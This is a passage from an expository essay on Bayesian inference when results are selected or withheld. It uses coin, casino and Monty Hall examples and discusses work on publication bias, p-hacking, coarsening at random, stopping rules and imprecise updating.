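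Asking what happened to the unreported results resolves some disagreements in this literature. In Yekutieli's example, students' abilities have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An exam score equals ability plus noise with variance 1, and colleges admit students who score above 0. A college professor who sees a score of 1 should predict an ability of 0.5. Yekutieli then considers a high-school teacher who may make predictions only for students with admissible scores, and calculates that the teacher should predict 0.10 for the same score.

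But 0.10 is correct only if each student resits the exam until they pass. If everyone sits it once, students who score 1 have an average ability of 0.5, whoever is predicting. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (Rasines and Young, 2020) gives a better version of the example, in which a university knows only the grades of the students it admitted. The university has to correct for the missing grades to estimate the average ability of the whole population, because all the grades depend on that one average, but not to estimate the ability of each admitted student.

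Yekutieli also objects to Senn's analysis, arguing that a drug's effect is a constant and should therefore count as fixed. If two unrelated drugs score 0 and 2, the ordinary posterior average for the drug that scored 2 is 0.4, and Yekutieli's adjusted figure is 0.164. The adjusted figure would be right if the laboratory had repeated the screen on these two drugs until the second one won. In Senn's example, the laboratory runs the screen once and would have reported the other drug if it had done better, so I think 0.4 is correct. A drug's effect is constant in both cases, so its being constant can't determine which figure is right.

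### Which cases does the prior describe?

Other disagreements remain even when everyone agrees on how the data arose. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, proposes that Bayesians condition on selection anyway, so that their conclusions apply specifically to settings with the same kind of selection. This changes the likelihood, but Harville points out that we can also read it as a change to the prior.

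Rasines and Young explain that dividing the likelihood by the probability of selection has the same effect as dividing the prior by it. In the coin example, the observer would start with a probability of 80/269, or about 0.30, that the coin is biased, and then update on three heads in the ordinary way, which gives 5/12. This looks odd for a single batch. Someone who thinks the coin is equally likely to be biased or fair has no reason to start at 0.30 just because the experimenter might have kept quiet. Rasines and Young interpret the new prior as giving extra protection to parameter values that rarely lead to a report, where the ordinary posterior is least accurate. On this reading, the resulting probability is no longer the observer's actual belief.

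However, 5/12 can be the right belief after a single batch. Suppose an archivist has followed up hundreds of reported coins and found that half were biased. The archivist's prior of 1/2 describes *reported* coins, so it already includes the evidence that a batch qualified. When a new report of exactly three heads arrives, the archivist should compare 4/7 with 4/5, which gives 5/12. If half of the reported coins are biased, then 80 in 269 of all coins are biased, which is the modified prior.

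Before correcting for selection, an observer should check which coins the prior describes. A prior about coins in general goes with the ordinary likelihood, and a prior about reported coins goes with the likelihood divided by the probability of being reported. Mismatching the two either counts the selection twice or leaves it out.

### Vague priors do badly under selection

Yekutieli's main simulation shows that a poor prior can make credible intervals less reliable for selected effects. It contains 100,000 genes, most with effects close to zero, and adds noise of variance 1 to each measurement. A standard screening procedure selects the 932 genes whose measurements are more than 3.111 from zero. With the prior that generated the data, the 95% credible intervals contain the true effect for 888 of these genes (95.3%). With a flat prior, the intervals contain the true effect for 95.1% of all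 100,000 genes, but for only 610 of the 932 selected ones (65%).

The failure comes from the flat prior, which treats an effect of 50 as no less plausible than an effect of 0. Rasines and Young explain why this does little harm without selection. If a true effect is far above the threshold, its measurement will almost always pass and needs no correction. If the true effect is near zero, the measurement passes only when the noise is large, and it then needs a big correction. A very wide prior implies that effects are probably large, so it leads to almost no correction. In a comment on Senn's 2013 essay, Dawid said that selection can make the answer enormously more sensitive to the prior.

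For an analyst without a good prior, Yekutieli recommends keeping the flat prior and dividing the likelihood by the probability of selection. The table shows the posterior average for two of the selected genes.

| Measured effect | Flat prior | Flat prior, divided likelihood | Prior that generated the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.40 | 3.40 | 1.88 | 1.68 |
| 5.59 | 5.59 | 5.48 | 4.59 |

Dividing by the probability of selection works well near the threshold. Far above it, that probability is close to 1, so dividing changes almost nothing, while the true prior still lowers the estimate because effects that large are rare. Dividing can partly make up for missing prior knowledge, but the only information it adds is about the threshold.

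Rasines and Young accept the divided likelihood but object to keeping the same flat prior. Analysts use a flat prior because it has little influence and gives intervals with the right frequentist coverage, but both properties depend on seeing every result. Rasines and Young argue that when only results past a threshold are seen, a prior meant to be neutral has to depend on that threshold.

A large sample doesn't solve this either. García Rasines and Young (2026) prove in *Local asymptotics of selection models with applications in Bayesian selective inference* that, as the sample grows, the posterior from a divided likelihood approaches the posterior from a normal model with the same kind of selection and a flat prior. The analyst's original prior stops mattering, as in the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, but the limiting posterior often has the wrong frequentist coverage, especially when only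 results on one side of a threshold are reported.

### Correct on average, wrong for some values

Even a good prior doesn't provide the frequentist guarantee that a 90% interval will contain the true value at least 90% of the time, whatever that value is. Rasines and Young consider a true value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement with noise of variance 0.2 that is reported only if it is positive. If the true value is −0.5, the measurement is positive about 13% of the time, and the ordinary 90% credible interval contains −0.5 in only about 57% of those cases. If the true value is below about −0.67, the interval never contains it. Over all reported cases, with true values drawn from the prior, the intervals still contain the true value 90% of the time.

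Rasines and Young think most Bayesians would find this behaviour too extreme. They also point out that it isn't always clear whether a parameter is fixed or random, because what would have happened to an unreported result may not be well defined. They therefore suggest using the divided likelihood to be safe.

I agree with them about the difficulty, but I am less sure about the remedy. It protects against hidden repetition, but if the experimenter made only one batch, an observer who used it would answer 5/12, while the long-run share of biased coins is 27/43. The number of batches is a matter of fact that the observer can often ask about.

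### Published studies

Journals also select results, and readers usually can't see the rejected studies. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Supplement to the paper Identification of and correction for publication bias*, work out how this selection matters for a Bayesian reader who knows how the chance of publication depends on a study's result. They compare two kinds of prior that they describe as extremes.

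With an "unrelated parameters" prior, every study estimates something different, such as the effect of a different drug. Selection then doesn't change the posterior from a published study. Large true effects are more common among published studies than among all studies, and this shift in the prior exactly cancels the division of the likelihood by the probability of publication. With a "common parameters" prior, all the studies estimate the same quantity, and the reader does have to divide by the probability of publication, as for a coin that the experimenter tossed repeatedly.

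The error from ignoring selection grows as reports accumulate. Suppose three laboratories each toss the same coin in batches until one qualifies, and each publishes a result of exactly three heads. A reader who ignores the selection will count each paper as support for the biased coin, calculating a likelihood ratio of (27/16)³ and a probability of 0.83 that the coin is biased. Each paper is in fact evidence against the biased coin, because the correct ratio is (5/7)³, which gives a probability of 0.27.

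Real research fields usually fall between the two extremes. Trials of similar drugs have something in common, as the drugs in Senn's class did, so the unpublished trials carry some information about the published ones.

Selective publication can even be sensible. Andrews and Kasy imagine a journal whose readers choose policies to reduce poverty. Each study tests a different policy, a typical policy doesn't help, and publishing a study has a cost. The journal does best to publish only the studies whose results make the policy look good enough to justify that cost. Published estimates are too high on average, but readers with the right prior don't need to correct for the selection, because the studies are about unrelated policies.

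### Hacking a posterior

Researchers sometimes run many analyses and report whichever one looks best, a practice called *p-hacking*. In *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*, Giordano (2025) argues that Bayesian methods are not immune to it. He describes two ways to go wrong, using an example from the webcomic xkcd in which scientists test jelly beans of many colours for a link to acne.

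Researchers can mislead readers by calculating a posterior for every colour and reporting the most striking one as if it were for a typical colour. The posterior may be correct for that colour, but a reader will assume that the researchers chose the colour in advance and would have reported it whatever they found. Giordano, reasoning in purely Bayesian terms, calls it malpractice to hide the selection.

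The other way is a variation on his example of researchers who report an average only if it is very close to 20. Here they repeat the experiment until a measurement is that close to 20, then report a posterior centred on 20. The correct likelihood is flat, because they would have reported a number close to 20 whatever the true value was, so the posterior should equal the prior. This is a more extreme version of the coin example, in which a qualifying batch turns up sooner or later.

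Giordano sets up the example with a different true value for each measurement, but his calculation applies only if the researchers measure a single true value repeatedly. If every measurement had its own true value, and the prior were as wide as he assumes, a measurement near 20 would be good evidence that its true value was near 20. The reported posterior would then be correct, however many other measurements the researchers had thrown away. As with the coins, it matters whether they discarded the true value along with the data.

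In 1963 Edwards, Lindman and Savage defended the Bayesian view of stopping rules and looked for a case in which the reason for stopping would matter. Their example was a naturalist who counts lions at a watering hole until the lions chase him away. The three admitted that they couldn't think of a serious example. Giordano answers that p-hacking is one.

He concludes that a hacked posterior is either a misleading summary or the product of a wrong likelihood. Yekutieli's gene example shows a third possibility. An analyst could publish all 100,000 measurements, use the correct likelihood for each one and explain exactly how the 932 were chosen, but with a flat prior, about a third of the intervals for those genes would still miss the true values.

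## When the person choosing knows more than you see

The choice terms cancelled in the casino because the player knew nothing about the machines beyond their recorded payouts. Now suppose the player is the mechanic who serviced both machines last week. The mechanic always starts on the better machine, or tosses a coin if the two are equally good, and today starts on A. This choice has probability 1 if only A is good, 0 if only B is good, and 1/2 if the machines are alike. An observer who knows about the mechanic should raise the probability that A is good from 0.5 to 0.75 before the first payout. If A then pays out, the probability rises to 12/13, or about 0.92, compared with 0.8 if an ordinary player had chosen A.

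This observer sees every choice and every payout but still can't ignore the sampling rule. As with the rattling machine, the player reacted to something missing from the record, so the choice terms depend on θ.

### Monty Hall

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host knows where the car is and must open one of the other two doors to show a goat. He opens door 3 and offers to let the contestant switch to door 2.

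Marilyn vos Savant wrote in a 1990 magazine column that switching wins two times in three. Most people think instead that the two closed doors are now equally likely to hide the car. Thousands of readers sent her letters, and some mathematicians told her she was utterly wrong.

The calculation uses the probability that the host opens door 3 for each position of the car. This probability is 1 if the car is behind door 2, because he has to open door 3, and 0 if the car is behind door 3, because he can't. If the car is behind door 1, he may open either of the others, and he opens door 3 with probability *q*. If he opens door 3, switching therefore wins with probability 1/(1 + *q*). *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (Rosenthal, 2008) gives this formula and the one for when he opens door 2, which is 1/(2 − *q*).

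| *q* | Switching wins if he opens door 3 | Switching wins if he opens door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 4/5 | 4/7 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The famous answer of 2/3 assumes that *q* is 1/2. A host who hates walking to door 3 opens it only when he must, so when he does open it, the car is certainly behind door 2. But a contestant who always switches wins two games in three whatever *q* is, because switching wins exactly when the first pick was wrong. Switching also never does worse than sticking, since 1/(1 + *q*) is at least 1/2. (A contestant who wants the exact probability but doesn't know *q* has a separate problem.)

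Now suppose the host has forgotten where the car is. He tosses a coin to choose between doors 2 and 3, then opens door 3 and reveals a goat. In 300 such games he opens door 3 in 150 and exposes the car in 50 of them. In the other 100, the car is behind door 1 in 50 and behind door 2 in 50, so switching wins half the time. He opens door 3 with probability 1/2 wherever the car is, so that probability cancels in Bayes' rule. The only evidence is the goat, which rules out door 3 and favours neither of the others. The forgetful host's choice is therefore ignorable, like the win-chaser's and unlike the knowing host's.

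In Rosenthal's version, the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally pushes a door open. *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls* argues that this story is logically equivalent to the original puzzle, and offers an amended version in which the answer is 1/2. The disagreement is over whether the fall could have exposed the car. The answer is 1/2 if it could, and 2/3 if the host could only have fallen against a goat's door.

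*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Fallis and Lewis, 2026) cites more than two dozen published explanations that get 2/3 without asking how likely the host was to open door 3 in each case. In one common argument, the contestant's door has a 1/3 chance at first, and the host can't open it, so the contestant learns nothing about it and the remaining 2/3 must go to door 2. But the forgetful host can't open the contestant's door either, and with him the answer is 1/2. Some writers add that the contestant knew in advance that the host would show a goat. That excludes the forgetful host, but the argument still gives the wrong answer for a host who opens door 3 whenever he can (*q* = 1). Rosenthal called this kind of reasoning shaky in 2008 but, as Fallis and Lewis point out, endorsed it in print a year later.

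Even the offer to switch can be evidence. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the car, anyone who accepts the offer loses.

### Naive and sophisticated spaces

Grünwald and Halpern attribute the usual mistake to conditioning in the wrong space. The *naive space* contains only the possible states of the world, here the car's three possible locations. Someone who works in it crosses out door 3 and rescales the other two probabilities to 1/2 each. The *sophisticated space* pairs each state with what the observer might see or hear in that state, which gives four entries for Monty Hall.

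| Car is behind | Host opens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | (1 − *q*)/3 |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | *q*/3 |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 |

When the host opens door 3, the contestant keeps the two entries in which he does so. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a probability of 1/(1 + *q*) for door 2.

The distant observer in the casino needed the same kind of list to interpret the friend's phone call. Such a list can be enormous or hard to draw up, so it helps to know when the naive space is good enough.

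### Coarsening at random

The naive space gives the right answer for a report if the report is equally probable in every state it leaves open, because Bayes' theorem then multiplies the prior of each of those states by the same number, which cancels. This is Dawid and Dickey's condition for taking a selective report at face value. Statisticians now call it *coarsening at random*, because the report is a coarser description of the true state.

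No host who follows the usual rules can satisfy the condition for both doors. When he opens door 3, the car could be behind door 1 or door 2. If it is behind door 2, he opens door 3 with probability 1, so the condition requires him to do the same when the car is behind door 1. By the same reasoning, the condition for door 2 requires him to open door 2 with probability 1 when the car is behind door 1, and he can't do both. With *q* = 1, the naive answer is right when he opens door 3 and badly wrong when he opens door 2. With *q* strictly between 0 and 1, it is wrong whichever door he opens.

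The naive answer must be wrong for at least one of the doors the host might open. It raises the probability that the prize is behind the contestant's door from 1/3 to 1/2, whichever door the host opens. If that were right, the probability would have to be 1/2 before the host opens a door, because a prior must equal the average of the posteriors that might follow it.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that the same conflict arises whenever an informant has exactly two possible reports and they overlap, unless the overlap is certain or impossible. For example, the informant who describes a die roll as either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6" has overlapping reports, because 3 and 4 fit both. If the possible reports never overlap, as when the informant always says "odd" or "even", the condition holds automatically.

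It can also hold when reports overlap, if the informant chooses what to look at without regard to the truth and then reports the result. The forgetful host, for example, tosses a coin to pick a door and shows whatever is behind it, so he shows a goat behind door 3 with probability 1/2 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2.

The usual host's choice is informative because he both knows where the car is and has promised never to open the contestant's door. His knowledge alone wouldn't be enough. Suppose that a host who knows where the car is picks at random between the two doors with goats, even if one of them is the contestant's. He opens door 3 with probability 1/2 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so the two are equally likely after he opens it.

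A host who doesn't know where the car is could produce exactly the same reports as this one by peeking behind a random door and trying again whenever he saw the car. Grünwald and Halpern show that every reporting process that satisfies coarsening at random could similarly have come from someone who picks a way of looking, looks, and then either reports the result or discards it and starts again. The chance of starting again is the same in every state.

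An observer usually can't check the condition from the reports alone. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that any pattern of reports is compatible with it when the number of possible states is finite. A viewer who recorded which door the host opened in every show, but never saw where the car was, could not refute it. Grünwald and Halpern add that the condition can still have absurd consequences. In Monty Hall, it would imply that the car is always behind the contestant's door or never is.

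This problem arises in medical studies when patients drop out. If a study measures changes in blood pressure, a dropout's result could be anything, and the condition requires that the probability of dropping out be the same whatever the result would have been. (This is the simplest form of Rubin's "missing at random.") The condition fails when patients leave because the drug is making them worse.

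*Non-ignorable fuzziness in granular counts* (2026) finds that the condition typically fails for vague counts, using the example of RNA-seq data, which measure gene activity. A report of "about 40" might describe a true count of 40 or 46, but it fits 40 better. If a report is more probable when it fits better, its probability depends on which of the possible counts is true, and the analyst has to model the reporting as well as the counts.

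### A pilot toss that nobody reported

An experimenter can know more than the observer by having seen extra data. Take the coin that is equally likely to be fair or to land heads with probability 0.75. The experimenter makes a pilot toss and doesn't report it. If it lands heads, the experimenter runs a two-toss experiment, and if it lands tails, a four-toss experiment. The observer receives the complete results of a two-toss experiment, in which both tosses landed heads.

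Someone who takes the plan as given compares 9/16 with 4/16 and gets 9/13, or 0.692, for the biased coin. But the planner chose two tosses because the pilot toss was heads, which has probability 0.75 with the biased coin and 0.5 with the fair one. The likelihoods become 27/64 and 8/64, and the posterior is 27/35, or 0.771. As a check, among 64 coins of each kind, the pilot toss would on average be heads for 48 biased coins and 32 fair ones, and two more heads would follow for 27 of the biased coins and 8 of the fair ones.

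The correction can reverse a conclusion. If a four-toss experiment gives three heads and a tail, the probability that the coin is biased, based on those results alone, is 27/43, or about 0.63. But the choice of four tosses shows that the pilot toss was tails, and including that toss lowers the probability to 27/59, or about 0.46.

If the planner reports the pilot toss, the plan cancels again. The observer then has three heads, which have probability 27/64 for the biased coin and 8/64 for the fair one, and the choice of two tosses adds nothing. The plan was informative only because it depended on a result that was missing from the record. It is less informative if the planner follows the pilot only some of the time. For example, if the planner runs two tosses with probability 0.8 after a head and 0.2 after a tail, two heads from a two-toss experiment give the biased coin a probability of about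 0.745. If the pilot toss used an unrelated coin, that probability is 0.692, because the hidden result isn't evidence about the coin in question.

### Dropping what follows the best average

Experimenters can also use hidden information after collecting the data. Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation of an adaptive design*, describe an experimenter who finishes a study, finds the point where the running average was highest, and discards all later data, which makes the study look as if it stopped early.

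Suppose the experimenter tosses the coin twice, counts a head as 1 and a tail as 0, and keeps the earlier toss if the running averages tie.

| Actual tosses | What the experimenter reports | Probability, biased | Probability, fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, head | One head | 9/16 | 4/16 |
| Head, tail | One head | 3/16 | 4/16 |
| Tail, head | Tail, head | 3/16 | 4/16 |
| Tail, tail | One tail | 1/16 | 4/16 |

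The experimenter reports a single tail only after tossing two tails, because a head on the second toss would have raised the average and the experimenter would have reported it. The correct probability that the coin is biased is therefore 1/5. An observer who takes the report at face value would get 1/3.

The observer can update correctly on the other two reports without knowing about the dropping. "One head" gives 0.6 either way, because the experimenter reports it whenever the first toss lands heads. It is equally probable after both sequences that begin with a head, so it satisfies coarsening at random. "One tail" does not, because it has probability 1 after two tails and 0 after a tail and then a head. The error from ignoring the dropping grows with the number of tosses. If the experimenter made ten tosses and reports a single tail, all ten were tails, and the probability of the biased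 coin is 1/1025.

Kristensen and Parner call a design *well-behaved* if it meets the two conditions that let the sampling rule cancel in the casino. Each outcome must be independent of earlier rounds given θ and the current choice, and each choice must be independent of θ given the earlier rounds. Dropping data violates the second condition, because the decision to keep the second toss depends on how it landed, and so on the coin. The hidden pilot toss also violates it.

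### A stopping threshold that carries information

Kristensen and Parner argue that even an ordinary early-stopping rule can fail to cancel, depending on the prior. They imagine two investigators, A and B, who study the same treatment. A always collects ten observations. B checks the average after five, stops if it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise collects five more. In their simulated study, the true effect is 2, each observation has a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is 1. The first five observations average 0.77, so B continues, and both investigators end up with the same ten observations, which average 0.88.

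If B is a frequentist, B would correct for the possibility of stopping, which raises the estimate to 1.2. If A and B are Bayesians who share a normal prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, both get a posterior mean of 0.89, because the factor for the stopping rule cancels as usual.

But Senn had asked why two Bayesians with the same beliefs would run different trials. Kristensen and Parner respond by treating the threshold as an unknown quantity that may be related to the effect. In their example, the threshold equals the true effect minus 0.5, plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. B's decision to continue then shows that the threshold was above 0.77, so the true effect is probably above about 1.27. The posterior mean for B's trial rises to 1.62, while A's stays at 0.89, because A would have continued anyway. If B had stopped, the correction would have lowered the estimate.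 If the threshold is unrelated to the effect, there is no correction.

This correction suits an outsider who sees the data but not the threshold. B knows the threshold was 1, which under the same assumptions suggests an effect of about 1.5. Combining the threshold with the ten observations gives a posterior mean of about 1.48. Once the threshold is known, it and the first five results determine the decision to continue, so the decision adds no further evidence. The threshold itself is still evidence, and it would be equally informative to A. It is the same kind of evidence as the manufacturer's tip that made loyal players' loyalty informative.

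The size of the correction also depends on assuming that the threshold tracks the true effect with an error of only 0.1. The threshold would then be a far more precise measurement than the trial, whose average has a standard error of about 0.63, and someone who could set it that well wouldn't need the trial. With an error of 1 instead, the same formula gives a posterior mean of about 1.21.

A weaker link is plausible, since people who design trials often have unpublished earlier results. Kristensen and Parner suggest asking clinicians both what effect they expect and at what observed effect they would stop, to see whether the answers are related. Their general conclusion, that the stopping rule drops out only under a particular kind of prior, is correct. But an analyst who knows the threshold should ask what it implies about the effect, and then leave the decision to stop or continue out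 of the update.

### When ignoring the rule is itself a strong claim

In the examples so far, somebody withheld information. Linero (2021), in *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior*, describes a problem that arises even when the record contains everything the chooser reacted to. Suppose doctors use facts in each patient's file to choose the dose of a drug, and an analyst has the files. Nothing outside the file affects both the dose and the outcome.

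For the doctors' rule to be ignorable, the analyst also needs a prior in which how the facts affect the dose is independent of how they affect the outcome. Linero shows that with many facts, such a prior amounts to near certainty that there is hardly any *selection bias*, even though it seems harmless and Bayesian software makes it easy to use. Selection bias here means the difference between the average outcome of the patients who got a certain dose and the average outcome if everyone had got it. It can arise, for example, when sicker patients get larger doses.

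In the simplest version of Linero's model, the outcome and the dose are both weighted sums of the facts plus random noise, and the outcome also depends on the dose. Let βⱼ be the weight of fact *j* for the outcome and φⱼ its weight for the dose. If the facts are unrelated to one another and every variance is 1, the selection bias at a dose of 1 is

Σ φⱼβⱼ / (1 + Σ φⱼ²), with both sums running over all the facts.

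With independent priors centred on zero, each product φⱼβⱼ is as likely to be positive as negative, so the products largely cancel. For P facts, the numerator typically grows like √P and the denominator like P. The prior for the selection bias is therefore roughly normal around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√P, which is 0.1 for 100 facts and about 0.03 for 1,000.

Linero calls this *prior dogmatism*. The definition of selection bias doesn't involve the facts in the file, so a hospital shouldn't become more confident that its doctors treat sicker and healthier patients alike just because it records more facts about each patient. Linero proves that the data don't overwhelm this prior when the number of facts grows as fast as the number of patients, because the estimated effect of the dose has a bias comparable in size to the selection bias.

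Linero tested this on simulated data with 200 observations and 1,000 covariates (the statistical name for such facts), repeating each setting 200 times. The table gives the share of 95% credible intervals that contained the true effect.

| Selection bias in the simulated data | Independent priors | Linked priors |
|---|---|---|
| Varies at random | 19% | 94% |
| Large | 0% | 96% |
| None built in | 90% | 95% |

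Under the linked prior, facts that influence the dose can also influence the outcome. The analyst estimates how the doctors choose doses, predicts each patient's dose from the file, and adds the prediction to the outcome model as a covariate. But when there is no selection bias, the intervals are about 40% wider than with independent priors.

Linking the priors makes sense in the doctors' case because they presumably base the dose on things that matter to patients' health. Evidence that a fact influences the dose is then also evidence that it influences the outcome, and an analyst who ignores how doctors choose loses that evidence. The problem is milder when the covariates are strongly related. If a thousand measurements mostly reflect five underlying conditions, the prior for the selection bias depends on those five conditions rather than on a thousand separate measurements.

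DiTraglia and Liu (2025), in *Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference*, start from the same criticism. They remark that an analyst who believed there was no selection bias would have no reason to adjust for the covariates. They predict the outcome and the treatment separately, each from the covariates alone, and estimate the treatment effect from how the errors of the two predictions vary together. Independent priors on the two sets of prediction weights don't rule out selection bias, however many covariates there are. With *p* covariates and *n* observations, the bias of their method is of order *p*²/*n*², compared with *p*/*n* for the standard method, so it is much smaller when there are many more observations than covariates.

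## Updating when the sampling rule is unknown

The observer across the casino knows that the player used A again but has never met the player. The best remedy is to learn the player's rule or get the full history. If neither is possible, the observer can assign probabilities to the possible rules, which still gives a single answer. An observer unwilling to do that can report the range of answers those rules allow, or choose the answer whose worst result across the rules is least bad.

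### How much of the rule the observer needs

The full history is the best thing to ask for, because nobody then has to describe the rule. If the payouts are lost, the observer needs only the part of the rule that affects the event. Let *s* be the probability that the player returns to A after a success, and *f* the probability after a failure. The player returns with probability 0.8*s* + 0.2*f* if A is good and 0.2*s* + 0.8*f* if it is bad. With even prior odds,

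P(A is good | the player used A again) = 0.2 + 0.6 × *s*/(*s* + *f*).

So the observer only needs to know the ratio of the two return probabilities. If a friend of the player says that a return is three times as likely after a win as after a loss, the answer is 0.65.

Watching the player's choices on other evenings doesn't distinguish the win-chaser from the inspector unless we also see payouts. If each evening has fresh machines, the first play succeeds half the time, so the player returns on a share (*s* + *f*)/2 of evenings, which is half for both. Longer evenings don't help either. Swapping successes with failures and good machines with bad ones turns the win-chaser into the inspector but leaves the casino unchanged, so their choices have the same probabilities however many evenings we watch. Seeing one payout and the choice that followed it would tell us which of the two the player is.

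A high return rate narrows the range of possible answers. If a player returns on 90% of evenings, *s* + *f* = 1.8, so both probabilities are at least 0.8 and the answer lies between 0.47 and 0.53. But Zaffalon and Miranda (2014) warn in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* that we usually can't tell from incomplete data how they became incomplete, even when the conclusion depends on it.

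Sometimes nobody can even list the other observations that were possible. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a puzzle in which a soldier, Judy Benjamin, is lost in a region with four equally likely quarters, two Blue and two Red. Before her radio fails, headquarters tells her that it isn't sure where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area, one of the two Red quarters. To use Bayes' theorem, she would need to know what else headquarters might have said, and when. One popular method picks the new probabilities that fit the message and otherwise stay as close as possible to the old ones. It makes Blue more likely than Red whatever odds the message gives, unless they are even. Grove and Halpern model the possible messages more fully and get 1/2 for Blue, which seems more sensible, but any such model has to assume something about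 headquarters.

### Putting probabilities on the rules

Suppose the observer thinks the player is equally likely to be the loyal player or the win-chaser. Imagine 1,000 evenings with each. The loyal player returns to A on all 1,000, and A is good on 500 of them. The win-chaser returns on 500, and A is good on 400 of those. A is good on 900 of the 1,500 evenings with a return, so the probability that A is good given a return is 0.6.

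The return is also evidence about the player. The loyal player always returns and the win-chaser does so only half the time, so the probability that the player is loyal rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The answers are 0.5 for the loyal player and 0.8 for the win-chaser, so the correct average is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.6. A simple average gives 0.65, which is wrong because it keeps the weights at 1/2 each.

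The observer can also average the likelihoods before applying Bayes' theorem. The player returns with average probability (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 if A is good and (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 if it is bad, and odds of 0.9 to 0.6 again give a probability of 0.6 that A is good. The update is the same as for a player who tosses a coin to decide which habit to follow for the evening.

The same method works for a Monty Hall contestant who doesn't know *q*, the probability that the host opens door 3 when he has a choice. If the contestant considers all values of *q* from 0 to 1 equally plausible, their average is 1/2, and switching after the host opens door 3 wins with probability 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. Averaging 1/(1 + *q*) over those values instead wrongly gives 0.69. The famous 2/3 therefore holds for any contestant whose beliefs about *q* average 1/2, even if the host favors one door.

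Grünwald and Halpern (2014) point out in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that averaging the answers also fails to take account of what repeated play reveals about the player. Suppose the same player returns to A on a second evening, with fresh machines. The probability that the player is loyal rises to 4/5, and the probability that the new A is good is 0.56. After ten such evenings, the probability that the new A is good is practically 0.5. Someone who averages the two answers will say 0.65 every time.

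Assigning probabilities to the possible rules gives the observer an answer to act on and improve with experience, but the observer needs some basis for choosing those probabilities. If the observer has no idea about the player and gives *s* and *f* independent uniform priors, both average 1/2 and the answer is 0.5, the same as for the loyal player. Grünwald and Halpern describe a doctor in a similar position, who is deciding between flu and tuberculosis and learns the patient's neighbourhood, but doesn't know whether it is linked to either disease. With uniform priors over the possible links, the first patient's address doesn't change the probability of either disease. If that patient turns out to have tuberculosis, the probability of tuberculosis for a second patient from the same neighbourhood rises from *p* to 4*p*/(*p* + 3), or from 0.5 to 0.57.

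They show that when the doctor has seen only a few patients, a convenient prior like this can have a worse worst-case prediction error than ignoring the address. With more patients, the prior does almost as well as ignoring the address in the worst case and much better in most other cases. The criticism applies to priors that people choose for convenience. Someone whose prior expresses what they really believe never expects to do worse by using free information.

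### Reporting a range

An observer who won't put probabilities on the sampling rules can report the range of posteriors those rules allow. For the player's return to A, that range is 0.2 to 0.8, as found above. It is narrower than the full-history range of 1/17 to 16/17 because the player hadn't yet seen the second payout.

The range is sometimes enough to make a decision. A play on A succeeds with probability between 0.32 and 0.68, so whoever the player is, A is better than a machine that pays out 30% of the time and worse than one that pays out 70% of the time. The range isn't enough to choose between A and the untried B, which succeeds with probability 0.5. But if the observer knows only that the player is at least as likely to return after a win as after a loss, the range for A shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.68, so A is at least as good as B.

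*Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* (de Cooman and Zaffalon, 2004) develops this approach for missing data. In one example, a disease affects 1% of people, a test for it is always correct, and a patient's test result is missing. The probability that the patient is healthy is 99% only if positive and negative results are equally likely to go missing. It is 1 if only negative results go missing, and 0 if only positive ones do. Without knowing how results go missing, de Cooman and Zaffalon can say only that the probability is between 0 and 1, so the 1% prevalence no longer affects the answer.

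Their *conservative updating rule* handles cases with several missing facts. The analyst fills in the missing facts in every possible way, calculates the ordinary posterior for each, and reports the lowest and the highest. This allows for any process that removes facts, provided the process depends on the diagnosis only through those facts. For the two unseen payouts on A, the rule gives a range from 1/17 to 16/17. That range is correct if the news comes from a clerk who has the whole log and might mention the return only after two successes. It is too cautious if the observer saw the player return, so it helps to ask what the person behind the event could have known at the time.

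In the Monty Hall problem, after the host opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind the other closed door can be anywhere from 1/2 to 1. De Cooman and Zaffalon prefer one action to another only if its expected payoff is higher under every possible host. A host who opens door 3 whenever he can makes switching and sticking equally good, so they conclude that the contestant should remain undecided, though willing to switch for any payment, however small. This is strange, because switching is better with every other host. Remaining undecided is easier to justify if the host might also decline to open any door. The probability can then be anywhere from 0 to 1, because he might open a door only when the contestant has picked the car.

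### When the range is too wide to act on

The obvious objection is that a range like "between 0 and 1" is useless, and that learning something can make the observer's position worse. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2007) repeats an example by the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is 1/2. After the first toss, whatever its result, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this widening *dilation*, and it also happens in the casino, where the observer moves from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.2 to 0.8 on hearing either that the player returned or that the player left.

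Dilation can lead to bad decisions. Suppose two-thirds of the doctor's patients have flu and the rest have tuberculosis. If the doctor ignores addresses and always diagnoses flu, a third of the diagnoses are wrong, however the diseases are spread across the city. But if the doctor allows for every possible link between address and disease, each patient's probability of flu could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The safest response is then to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time.

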